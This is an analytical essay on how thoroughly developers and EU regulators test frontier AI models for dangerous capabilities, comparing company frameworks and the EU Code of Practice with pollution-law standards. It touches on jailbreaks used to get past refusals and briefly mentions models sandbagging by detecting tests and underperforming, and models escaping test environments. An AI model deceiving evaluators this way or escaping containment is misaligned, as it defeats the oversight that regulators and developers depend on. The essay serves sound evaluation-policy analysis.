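*Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's report on its members' emerging practices, states the criterion most directly. Evaluators should decide how much elicitation is sufficient by estimating "what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve given their resources and available alternatives". This includes considering how much attackers would probably invest and which techniques they could obtain. If a model is only slightly better than the last one, evaluators may be able to estimate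 the gains from elicitation using earlier assessments, but a bigger jump may require more experiments. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar rule for misuse.

The Frontier Model Forum also recommends that developers keep a version of the model with few safety restrictions for testing. Even attackers with few resources can often get past a model's refusals with basic fine-tuning or a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat its safeguards. The Forum warns that attackers might combine two models, one good at generating ideas and the other at carrying them out. A team that tests each model separately could find both safe and still underestimate such an attacker.

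OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best scaffolds available at the time. It also matches its testing to the access it expects attackers to have, so it would include fine-tuning if it planned to release the weights. OpenAI treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because elicitation techniques keep improving.

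These two commitments are hard to combine. If the test team has matched the attacker, its score is a ceiling on what that attacker could do, at least on the day of the test. But if the score is only a lower bound, a low result can't show that the model is below a threshold. In practice, when a model stays below preset levels on automated tests, an internal group of OpenAI leaders may conclude that it has not reached either of the framework's thresholds, High or Critical, and recommend no further action. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty about elicitation into account, but the framework doesn't specify how large a margin to leave.

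OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, also treats one-time results as lower bounds. It adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. A developer that does this no longer needs a stopping criterion, since it has accepted the safeguards without proof that they are necessary. But this approach becomes much more burdensome at higher thresholds. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, but at the Critical level it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The incentive to find that a model is below the threshold is therefore strongest at the Critical level, where a mistake would be most dangerous.

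OpenAI has announced changes to the 2025 framework but does not appear to have replaced it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company said it would develop the framework further, but the changes it described were about monitoring, alignment and security rather than how hard evaluators should try to elicit a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still used the existing framework to classify GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. At the end of that month, the company was still working on a framework for its new safety practices in training, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

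Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy came close to Redwood's argument. It required the company to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, and to assume that attackers might use jailbreaks or steal the weights. OpenAI's framework gives a planned release of the weights as its example of when to fine-tune, so it is less clear how much OpenAI would fine-tune a model to prepare for a theft.

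In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Even a fairly unskilled attacker could use both, so those tests did not meet Anthropic's own standard of matching a realistic attacker.

### A criminal group and a state

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if an attacker could use its model to complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Ten evaluators work on the model for six weeks, or about 15 person-months. They use a version that doesn't refuse, the best public scaffold and 50 million tokens per attempt, and the model completes 41% of the tasks. The table uses invented figures to compare two attackers the developer might have in mind.

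| | Small criminal group | State with stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 for three months | 100 for two years |
| Labour | 15 person-months | 2,400 person-months |
| Computing budget | $50,000 | $20 million |
| Access | Hosted model, with a risk of losing the account | The weights, with no monitoring |
| Methods | Public prompts and scaffolds | Public and secret methods, including fine-tuning |
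| Attempts at one target | About 10 | 1,000 or more |

The evaluators have put in as much labour as the criminal group would, are probably more skilled, and don't have to get past any safeguards. At $2 per million tokens, each attempt costs $100, so the group could afford at most 500 attempts across all its targets. The score of 41% is fairly good evidence that the group would stay below 50%, and the evaluators can reasonably stop until better public methods appear.

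The same work falls far short of what the state could do. The evaluators have done 1/160 of the state's labour and have not fine-tuned the model. If they now train it on expert solutions and the score rises to 54%, they can stop because the model has crossed the threshold. If the score rises only to 46%, they still can't claim to have matched the state. Matching its labour in another six weeks would take 1,600 people, who still might not find the state's secret methods.

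The number of attempts also changes the result. If the model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, the criminal group has about an 18% chance of at least one success in its ten attempts, while the state is almost certain to succeed in 1,000. Evaluators should therefore count the task as within the state's reach.

A stronger attacker may also need the model less. The state in the example may already employ people who can do most of the tasks, which is one reason the Forum's guidance mentions available alternatives. OpenAI allows for this by describing different users in its biological thresholds. The High threshold concerns help that would enable novices to create known biological threats, and part of the Critical threshold concerns help for experts who want to develop new ones. Evaluators may therefore need to decide separately for each threshold when to stop testing the same model, because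 elicitation that matches what a novice could do may fall far short of what an expert could do.

The developer usually chooses which attacker to assume, and this choice can decide the outcome. The developer in the example could stop at 41% and add no safeguards if it considered only the criminal group. To justify that choice, it would need good evidence that a state could not steal the weights, so the stopping criterion depends partly on the developer's computer security.

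### Using the calendar to measure new methods

Even a test team that clearly outdoes the attacker can use only the methods available at the time. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a buffer for better techniques or treating the results as valid for a limited time. Developers may also specify when to reassess a model, based on how fast they expect elicitation to improve in the relevant field.

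Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for evaluations every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In 2024, Anthropic changed the rule to require a comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. It used calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure those improvements. A fourfold increase in a model's effective compute, an estimate that combines training compute with improvements in training methods, also triggered an assessment.

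Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It paired these with early-warning tests, meant to detect when a model was approaching a dangerous level. The safety margin then had to cover only the improvements that might arrive before the next round of tests, which are much easier to forecast than improvements over the model's whole useful life.

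A calendar interval is a reasonable proxy because more people have usually tried more methods after six months than after one. Outsiders can also easily check it, and a developer can't avoid a retest by deciding that the latest scaffold isn't new. But the amount of progress in six months is very uncertain. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues implied that a year of new techniques was worth a 4- to 40-fold increase in training compute. Over six months, that is a factor of between 2 and about 6.3, which could fall below or above Anthropic's fourfold compute trigger.

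New methods also appear irregularly. Google's Project Zero published much higher scores on Meta's security tests about two months after Meta's report. Under a six-month rule, Meta's low scores could have stood for another four months. Developers could reduce this problem by also retesting whenever someone publishes a large improvement, but they would have to define "large" in advance.

OpenAI monitors for changes in elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed" rather than at fixed intervals. Reassessment can happen sooner this way, but outsiders can't tell when it is overdue. The framework also applies to existing models when OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys them, for example by enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights. The examples don't include a better scaffold from an outside team, although it could raise the model's score just as much.

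In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3, which centres on Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports set out arguments about the risk from Anthropic's models, and the roadmap sets dated goals for safety work. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company had since updated its thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and the reports' coverage dates.

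A series of dated reports could serve much the same purpose as the old six-month rule, since Anthropic could repeat its elicitation with newer methods for each one. This would work only if the company retested its older models instead of relying on their original scores. The August report also covers risks with no human attacker to match. It argues that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

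### Whether the frameworks justify their elicitation

A developer could adopt the relative criterion without showing that its test team has met it. In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, including how well they justified their elicitation. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

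Two of the assessment's four dimensions are most relevant to capability testing. The median score was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how companies define acceptable risk and turn it into thresholds. It was 21% for risk treatment, which includes monitoring a model and comparing the results with those thresholds. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% on risk treatment but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, so copying the leaders would not fully fix the weakness in risk analysis.

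The scores measure written commitments against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so they partly reflect how new AI risk management is. A company may also test more or less thoroughly than its framework requires. SaferAI's researchers checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a defined tolerance, evaluators can't work out how confident they need to be that they have matched an attacker. A company that accepts a 10% chance that a real attacker could do better can stop elicitation much sooner than one that accepts only 0.1%.

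*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also criticises phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leave important decisions to the company. Some revised frameworks had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. If a developer doubled the time between retests, for example, outsiders would need its reasons to judge whether progress in elicitation had slowed or the tests had become inconvenient.

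Vague wording can have legal consequences too. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could easily show that a developer missed a six-month deadline, but would find it much harder to prove that the developer failed to reassess a model "as needed".

Anthropic has tried a more direct comparison for its safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. Anthropic built an automated system, compared the system's findings with those from bounties on its biological-weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October.

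This tested how well Anthropic could get past its own filters, not how much dangerous ability it could elicit from a model. The company also judged the result itself. Still, comparing against what outsiders found gives better evidence than comparing headcounts. Open contests like Palisade's could provide a similar comparison for elicitation if every team used the same model. Teams with the skills and budget of a small criminal group would be fairly easy to recruit. Anthropic hopes its system will help it stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers, but those attackers have little reason to enter a bounty and reveal what they can do.

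## The EU Code of Practice and state-of-the-art elicitation

The EU's AI Act limits developers' discretion over how hard they try to elicit capabilities from the most advanced models. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (quoted from the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Article 55*). The duty has applied since August 2025 to providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those that are at least as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm.

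The phrase asks for both a standard and the leading methods, which are hard to combine because agreeing on a standard usually takes time, and the leading methods may have changed by then. The Act leaves the details to the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can choose to sign. Following the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance with the Act but does not conclusively prove it. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who chaired the drafting said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules.

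### What the Code requires

The Code defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities so that evaluators can accurately measure the full range that "can likely be attained". This is close to C_t(m), the best score over all known methods, although "likely" presumably excludes far-fetched ones.

An appendix requires evaluations to have "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation, and the appendix's examples include adjusting the model's computing budget, scaffold and tools, fine-tuning it and improving the prompts. The appendix doesn't specify how small the risk has to be. If "minimise" is taken literally, an evaluator could never stop, since trying one more method could always reduce the risk a little further. The only practical limit is the state of the art, so evaluators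 have to reduce the risk about as far as the leading techniques allow.

The techniques must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators. Under the Code, deception includes detecting a test and underperforming on it, which is one form of sandbagging. The Code does not prescribe a remedy, not even fine-tuning, which worked best in the studies of locked models.

Providers must at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios. This resembles the relative criterion in company frameworks, and the provider again largely chooses the actor, since it writes the scenarios. The Code gives no figures for these actors' resources. It does give figures for computer security, where it describes an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If "several" means four months,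 that is 40 person-months, well over twice the 15 that the ten evaluators in the earlier example put in.

Finally, providers must test the model the way they expect people to use it, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. Expected use includes products they are planning or considering, as well as known uses of similar models, unless the provider can rule out similar use of its own model. ARC Prize's official harness, for example, would probably have been a poor choice for a safety test of GPT-5.6 Sol, because it deleted reasoning that OpenAI's own products keep.

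The Code sets matching the attacker and matching the expected use as minimums, so it is stricter than the relative criterion alone. Evaluators who had clearly outdone a small criminal group would still have to use state-of-the-art techniques. The Code's introduction makes an exception where a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This exception may help with a weak model that fails even the easiest parts of a task, but a low score from a capable model is rarely conclusive.

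The Code also requires adequate time, staff and computing power for evaluations. It suggests 20 business days, for example, for most risks and methods, but that has to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests as well as elicitation. METR had half that time with Claude Opus 5.5, although that evaluation may not have been meant to satisfy the Code. Evaluators must also have engineering support to find and fix bugs and refusals that lower the score. METR would call these spurious failures.

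### Who decides what is state of the art

The Code defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of advanced models accept as the best at a given time. The state of the art does not depend on their agreement and can come from anyone.

Suppose every major provider tests hacking ability with 10 million tokens per attempt and accepts this as the best method. A government institute then shows that 50 million tokens reveal substantially more ability. A provider that stays at 10 million still follows best practice, at least until the other providers change their minds, but it no longer meets the Code's standard for elicitation. This is a strength of the definition, because providers can't lower the standard by agreeing to do less.

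The definition works less well once all the providers have caught up. If they all move to 50 million tokens and accept that as the best method, it becomes best practice, and the state of the art must by definition lie beyond it, even though nothing better may exist yet. A sensible regulator would presumably accept the best known method, but the wording doesn't quite allow for this.

Different teams may also be at the forefront in different areas. One may have the best scaffold, another the best training data and a third the largest token budget, and evaluators have no common measure for ranking them. The Code doesn't specify whether a provider has to be at the forefront in all three.

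The provider makes the first decision. It must keep a justification for any state-of-the-art method it relies on and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before it puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a Model Report, which describes how it elicited the model and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Five samples might reveal a scaffold that cuts off instructions, but they probably wouldn't show that a different fine-tuning recipe would have worked.

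The AI Office can disagree with the provider, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office on evaluation methods, according to the European Commission. A provider can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives developers an example to follow, based mainly on the Code, but METR warns that it may not fully comply.

The Code does not address whether unpublished methods count as state of the art. Its definition refers to the forefront of research without specifying that the research must be published. It would be unreasonable to hold a provider to a scaffold that a rival keeps secret, because the provider can't use it. But a provider could use its own secret methods in its tests, and it would have trouble describing those tests as state of the art if it left out a better method it already had. If it uses its secret methods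 in its products, the rule on expected use covers them anyway.

The Code is hardest to apply when an attacker's methods are secret. It requires providers to match the attacker's elicitation capabilities, not its methods, so a provider could comply by reaching an equally high score in some other way. But if the attacker is a state that publishes nothing, the provider cannot check whether its score is as high as the attacker's.

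### When a provider has to reassess a model

The Model Report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the safety margin, which must account for both possible under-elicitation and improvements in capability after the assessment. The provider must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, it might write that its conclusion fails if a new public elicitation method raises the score by more than ten points.

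The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code's examples include better evaluation methods, new tools and more inference compute. The table lists the main duties relevant to elicitation.

| Event | Duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone materially improves the state of the art in evaluation methods | Reassess the model and update its report | Within a reasonable time after the provider becomes aware |
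| The provider materially changes the model's capabilities, for example with new tools or more inference compute | Reassess the model and update its report | Before the change reaches the market |
| Time passes, and the model is still among the provider's most capable on the market | Give the AI Office an updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Time passes after the provider puts a model on the market | Assess whether the safety framework itself is still adequate | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |

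To update its report, the provider has to go through the full process of identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, though it can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. It must then give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it.

The six-month rule has three exceptions. A provider can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similar to or safer than one it has already assessed. Suppose a provider leaves a model alone for six months while outsiders publish several better scaffolds. The model's capability, in the sense of C_t(m), has risen, but the provider could invoke the first exception by arguing that the model itself has not changed.

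On that reading, only a particular event would trigger a retest of an unchanged model. Anthropic's 2024 six-month rule was stronger in this respect because it applied whether or not the model had changed.

Between full assessments, providers run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain date or amount of compute. These tests don't have to meet the appendix's elicitation requirements. Their results help determine whether a provider carries out a deeper assessment, so a poorly elicited score can again keep a model from being tested properly.

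The update rules nonetheless make the Code a provisional criterion. A provider can satisfy the elicitation requirement in January and have to repeat the work in June, even if it made no mistakes and hasn't changed the model.

### A new method in June

Suppose a provider decides that a model would be unacceptably risky without further safeguards if it could complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model scores 35% with the best methods available at the time. The provider adds a ten-point margin, concludes that the risk is acceptable at 45%, and puts the model on the market in January. In June, a university team publishes a scaffold that raises the same model's score from 35% to 55%.

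The Code requires the provider to monitor the model after release and lists public leaderboards, software repositories and work with outside researchers as possible sources of information. The time limit for an update starts when the provider becomes aware of the grounds for it, so a provider that monitors carelessly might get a few extra weeks to make the update, but it would risk breaching the monitoring requirement.

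Once the provider knows about the scaffold, it has to reassess the model, because the new method has materially improved the state of the art and the 20-point gain is twice the margin. It must rerun the hacking tests with June's best methods, which now include the scaffold. Combining the scaffold with other methods might push the score above 55%. The provider doesn't have to repeat unrelated work, such as tests of the model's ability to manipulate people, unless the scaffold is likely to affect those results too.

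If the provider confirms the 55%, the risk is no longer acceptable under its own rule. The provider must then restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. It must also update the Model Report and explain what changed. The Code sets no fixed deadline for these steps, only "a reasonable amount of time".

The effects can spread to other models. The provider may have excused a smaller model from some duties because the smaller model scored no higher than this one. If this model no longer counts as a safe reference, the provider has six months to find another or assess the smaller model in full.

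The answer is less obvious if the score was 15% in January and 35% in June. Adding the old ten-point margin gives 45%, which is acceptable, so the provider might argue that its justification still holds. But the Code lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as a reason to update, whatever the new score. The margin was also clearly too small, since a single method raised the score by 20 points in five months. If the provider doubles the margin to 20 points, the figure becomes 55% and the model fails.

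None of this makes the January test a breach, because the provider had to use the state of the art as of January, when the scaffold did not exist yet. The AI Office might take a different view if the scaffold only combined techniques that were already well known, as most of the improved scaffolds described earlier did. The June paper would then be evidence that the January elicitation had fallen short of the state of the art at the time.

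### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice", so much of what it expects on elicitation may never become public.

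The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the safety requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release. Elicitation is part of any external evaluation, but public accounts of the requests don't mention it separately.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that these requests went to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some from China. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she added that the Commission had sent the companies guidelines on carrying out an external evaluation, and that evaluators need expertise and enough time. These guidelines may be the closest thing so far to official advice on elicitation, but the Commission does not appear to have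 published them.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. It was still analysing the answers to the first requests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that investigations were possible but that requests for information always come first. The public record so far contains no decision on whether a provider's elicitation met the Code.

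The Commission may eventually test the standard itself. It is building secure environments for examining the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises a regulation, in force since 10 August, that covers how providers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. If those experts obtained a much higher score than the provider had reported, that would be direct evidence of an elicitation gap, but they would still have to show that the provider should have found it with the methods available at the time.

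Work on more general standards is at an early stage. The European Commission says the AI Office has been consulting experts on what qualifications external evaluators should have. AI Office staff also helped to write a paper on how much testing regulators can reasonably demand, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a three-step test for whether an evaluation is worth the burden it puts on the provider. According to Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, that burden includes computing, development work and disruption to deployment. The Commission's announcement of the paper, *New paper in Science* (2026), acknowledges that deciding how much testing is enough "is not straightforward". A regulator could use a proportionality test to decide when further elicitation would be too burdensome, but elicitation that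 stops for that reason may still have missed a dangerous ability.

Outsiders have begun to judge developers against the appendix anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares it with what eight developers report about their tests, such as flexible token limits in cyber evaluations. Such a comparison can show which kinds of method a developer mentions, but not whether the developer used them well enough to count as state of the art.

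### State laws in the US

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act appears to set a standard for elicitation. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risks and how they take account of standards and practices accepted across the industry. Those accepted practices are closer to the Code's "best practice" than to its "state of the art". Developers must review the framework every year, but they choose their own test methods. New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely. California can fine a developer for doing less than the best available elicitation only if the developer promised it in its framework.

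## Best available techniques in pollution law

A factory can nearly always add another filter, so pollution regulators also have to decide how much effort is enough. In the European Union, a reference document for each industry lists the best available techniques and the emission levels that plants achieve with them. Local authorities write limits based on those levels into each plant's permit and revise the limits when a new edition appears.

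The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2010), usually called the Industrial Emissions Directive, sets out this system. *Directive 2024/1785* (2024) amended it with effect from August 2024 and gave member states until July 2026 to change their national laws.

### What counts as best and available

Article 3 of the 2010 directive defines each word of the phrase. "Techniques" include the technology and the way a company designs, builds, maintains, operates and closes a plant. "Best" means most effective in achieving a high level of protection for the environment as a whole, and the 2024 amendment added protection of human health and the climate. A technique is "available" if it exists on a scale that lets the industry use it under economically and technically viable conditions, and the operator can reasonably access it.

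A filter that works only in a laboratory is therefore not an available technique, however good it is. Under the directive, it counts as an emerging technique if it could match or beat existing ones once commercially developed. This sets the standard some way behind the latest research, whereas the EU's Code of Practice for AI defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. AI developers also have no list like the one where a plant operator can look up what the law expects.

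### From shared data to a permit

To write or revise a reference document, the European Commission organises an exchange of information with member states, the industry, environmental and health groups, and the European Chemicals Agency. They compare how existing plants perform, which techniques the plants use and what those techniques cost. A standing forum of governments, industry and campaign groups gives an opinion on the draft. The Commission must publish this opinion and take it into account.

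The Commission then adopts the document's conclusions, its most important part, as a formal decision. The conclusions give the ranges of emission levels that plants achieve with the best available techniques under normal operating conditions. The table shows how these ranges affect individual plants.

| Subject | Rule | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the documents | The Commission aims to review each one every eight years, and each exchange of information may last at most four years | 13(1) |
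| Using the conclusions | They are the reference for permit conditions, but authorities may be stricter | 14(3) and 14(4) |
| Setting the limit | Authorities set the strictest limit the plant can achieve, without prescribing a technology | 15(2) and 15(3) |
| Excusing a plant | Authorities may allow higher emissions if the cost of compliance would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit | 15(5) |
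| Updating old permits | Authorities must reconsider permits, and plants must comply, within four years of new conclusions for their main activity | 21(3) |
| Plants that no conclusions cover | Authorities must reconsider the permit when better techniques allow a significant reduction | 21(4) |

Suppose a plant's permit allows 200 milligrams of a pollutant per cubic metre of waste gas. In March 2027, the Commission publishes new conclusions with a range of 50 to 120. The operator has to assess whether the plant can meet the strictest end of that range, and finds that 80 is the lowest level it can achieve. The authority sets the limit at 80, and the plant has until March 2031 to comply.

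If the site is too cramped for the usual equipment, reaching even 120 might cost far more than the environmental benefit justifies. The authority could then allow 150, but it would have to publish its reasons and reassess the exception at least every four years. The disproportionate cost must result from the plant's location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics, so an operator can't qualify merely because it is short of money. An exception also must not cause significant pollution or exceed the limits in the directive's annexes.

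### Three American standards

The US Clean Air Act treats cost differently depending on where a plant is and what it emits. *Best available control technology* applies to large new or modified plants in areas that meet national air quality standards. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title defines it as an emission limit based on the greatest reduction that the permitting authority considers achievable. The authority decides what is achievable case by case, taking energy, environmental and economic impacts into account.

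In areas that fail the air quality standards, such plants must instead meet the *lowest achievable emission rate*. This is the stricter of two limits: the toughest in any state's plan for that type of plant, and the toughest that such a plant has achieved in practice. An operator can avoid the state-plan limit by showing that it is unachievable. The U.S. Code doesn't list cost as a factor in this definition, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in guidance that costs play "less of a role" here than in decisions about best available control technology.

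Hazardous pollutants, such as benzene and mercury compounds, have a minimum standard based on the cleanest plants. If x₁ is the emission level of the cleanest plant, x₂ that of the next cleanest, and so on, the floor for existing plants is:

floor = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k) / k

For an industry with at least 30 plants, k is 12% of the plants for which EPA has emissions data. Under the U.S. Code, the average for such an industry leaves out plants that have only recently reached the lowest achievable emission rate. For a smaller industry, k is five. The floor for new plants is x₁, the level of the best-controlled similar plant.

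Suppose EPA has data for 50 plants. The cleanest 12 percent are six plants, which emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 units. The floor for existing plants is the average of those six, 4, and the floor for new plants is the lowest, 2. EPA considers costs only after it has set the floor, when it decides whether to require stricter limits, as EPA (2012) explained in a memo on power plants. A company therefore can't argue that matching the cleanest plants would be too expensive.

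Congress chose this approach because uncertainty about which pollutants were dangerous had hampered standards based on health effects, according to a court opinion published by FindLaw. EPA could find out what the cleanest plants achieved without first settling that question.

### Variation and the boiler standards

The simple average has a practical problem, because even a very clean plant has bad days. EPA therefore uses an upper prediction limit, an average emission level that the best plants should meet a set percentage of the time, 99% in the case of its boiler standards, according to the consultancy ALL4. For normally distributed results, a standard formula is:

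upper prediction limit = x̄ + t × s × √(1/r + 1/m)

Here x̄ is the average of r past test runs, s is their standard deviation, and m is the number of runs averaged in a future compliance test. The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table and is larger when there are fewer past runs.

Suppose each of the six plants had three test runs with a standard deviation of 1, and a compliance test also averages three runs. For the cleanest plant alone, x̄ is 2 and t is about 7, so the limit is 7.7. All six plants together provide 18 runs, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.9. The larger number of runs lowers t to about 2.6, so the limit is 7.0. The limit for new plants, which is based on the cleanest plant alone, would then be looser than the limit for existing ones.

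NACAA (2012), an association of state and local air agencies, found that EPA's proposed emission floors for boilers were looser for new plants than for existing ones in most categories. It accepted EPA's averages as generally correct but argued that the method overstated how much the best plants' emissions varied.

The boiler standards also show how long such disputes can last. In May 2014, EPA obtained 60 days to further explain its use of upper prediction limits to a federal appeals court, and it did so that July. EPA amended the standards in 2015. In March 2018, the court sent back EPA's decision to use 130 parts per million of carbon monoxide as the minimum standard for some types of boiler, asking for a better explanation. EPA (2022) published that explanation more than four years later, in October 2022, along with revisions to several other limits.

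### Delay, innovation and industry influence

Even without lawsuits, the European timetable is slow. Suppose a better technique becomes available in 2028, a year after new conclusions appear. On an eight-year cycle, the next edition would arrive in 2035, and existing plants would have until 2039 to comply, eleven years after the technique became available. A plant undergoing what the directive calls a deep industrial transformation could receive an extension until 2043. An authority may require more before these deadlines but doesn't have to. The US statutory schedule is no faster, since it requires EPA to review its hazardous-pollutant standards at least every eight years.

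A fixed list can also discourage invention, because a company that meets its limit gains little from going further, and a technique can't get onto the list until someone has used it at scale. European law tries to offset this. Operators may meet the limit with any technology, and authorities may relax the rules for up to 30 months while a plant tests an emerging technique. A plant may also get six years to comply instead of four if it aims for the emission levels associated with emerging techniques. The 2024 amendment created an innovation centre to track new methods, and the Commission must consider the centre's findings when it revises the documents.

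American law can also look beyond current practice in a given industry. In *Transfer of Technology in Determining Lowest Achievable Emission Rate (LAER)*, EPA (1988) supported borrowing controls from other types of plant. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), courts have let EPA base some standards for new plants on technology it can fairly project into the future, as long as the technology is not speculative. These measures weaken the objection but do not guarantee that anyone will develop the next technique.

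The European process also gives industry considerable influence, because companies know most about how their plants perform and what improvements cost. The Council of the European Union presents this as a strength, saying that industry experts are closely involved in developing "consensual and tailored" requirements. But consensus may favour limits that most companies can already meet. Campaign groups also take part in the exchange, but they normally see commercially sensitive data only in anonymised form. They can see the original data only if anonymising it would prevent an effective exchange, and only after signing a confidentiality agreement.

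The American floor is harder for an industry to negotiate because it depends on measured emissions. Companies can still argue about which plants are similar and how much their emissions vary. The boiler case shows that those arguments can change the result.

### A reference document for elicitation

Evaluators could borrow the central idea by publishing a dated list of elicitation methods for each type of dangerous ability. The list for hacking might require a version of the model that doesn't refuse, fine-tuning on a set of expert solutions, two named scaffolds, and ten attempts of 50 million tokens each. Every developer would have to do at least this much before using a low score to justify a release. Outsiders could check whether a developer had met these requirements, which is very difficult when the requirement is a phrase such as "state of the art".

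If developers were given only a list of methods, they could follow it badly, for example by fine-tuning with poor settings or leaving a scaffold half broken, and benefit from the lower capability score. The European system avoids a similar problem by attaching emission levels to its techniques, and evaluators could set comparable performance levels using a reference model.

Suppose several experienced teams apply the listed methods to the same recent open-weight model, and it completes between 62% and 68% of a set of hacking tasks. The document would record that range. Before testing a new model, a developer would have to show that its set-up brought the reference model to at least 62%. A team that reached only 51% would know something was wrong with its tools or its training. Developers could also use different methods if these did equally well, just as a plant can meet its emission limit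 with any technology.

This would be a good test of competence, but it wouldn't show that the same methods suit the new model. Naptime, for example, helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than it helped weaker models. The body running the system would have to replace the reference model often and keep some tasks secret, so that developers couldn't tune their set-ups to the answers.

AQMD, Los Angeles's air agency, publishes requirements for more than 100 categories of equipment at smaller sites, but its staff set requirements case by case for major polluters. Evaluators could similarly use only a standard list of elicitation techniques for models well behind the frontier. For the most capable models, they could also require additional techniques chosen case by case.

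Later editions could draw on past cases. EPA's *RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse (RBLC)* is a searchable database of air permits that lists the control methods and emission limits in each. It can also record whether anyone has confirmed that a plant was built as its permit required. A similar database for elicitation would let evaluators see which methods had worked on comparable models.

### Expiry dates, triggers and costs

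An elicitation document would need to expire much sooner than an industrial one. On an eight-year cycle, a document written in late 2018, before GPT-3, would only now be reaching its end. Six months would be more realistic, but the information exchange would then have to take weeks instead of years. A small expert group could probably manage that more easily than a large forum, although it would hear from fewer people.

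The body could also reopen the list early if someone published a method that raised the reference model's score by, say, ten points. Because the model's weights would be open, any researcher could check the claim without the developer's permission. This trigger would not catch a method that helped only newer models or one that an attacker kept secret.

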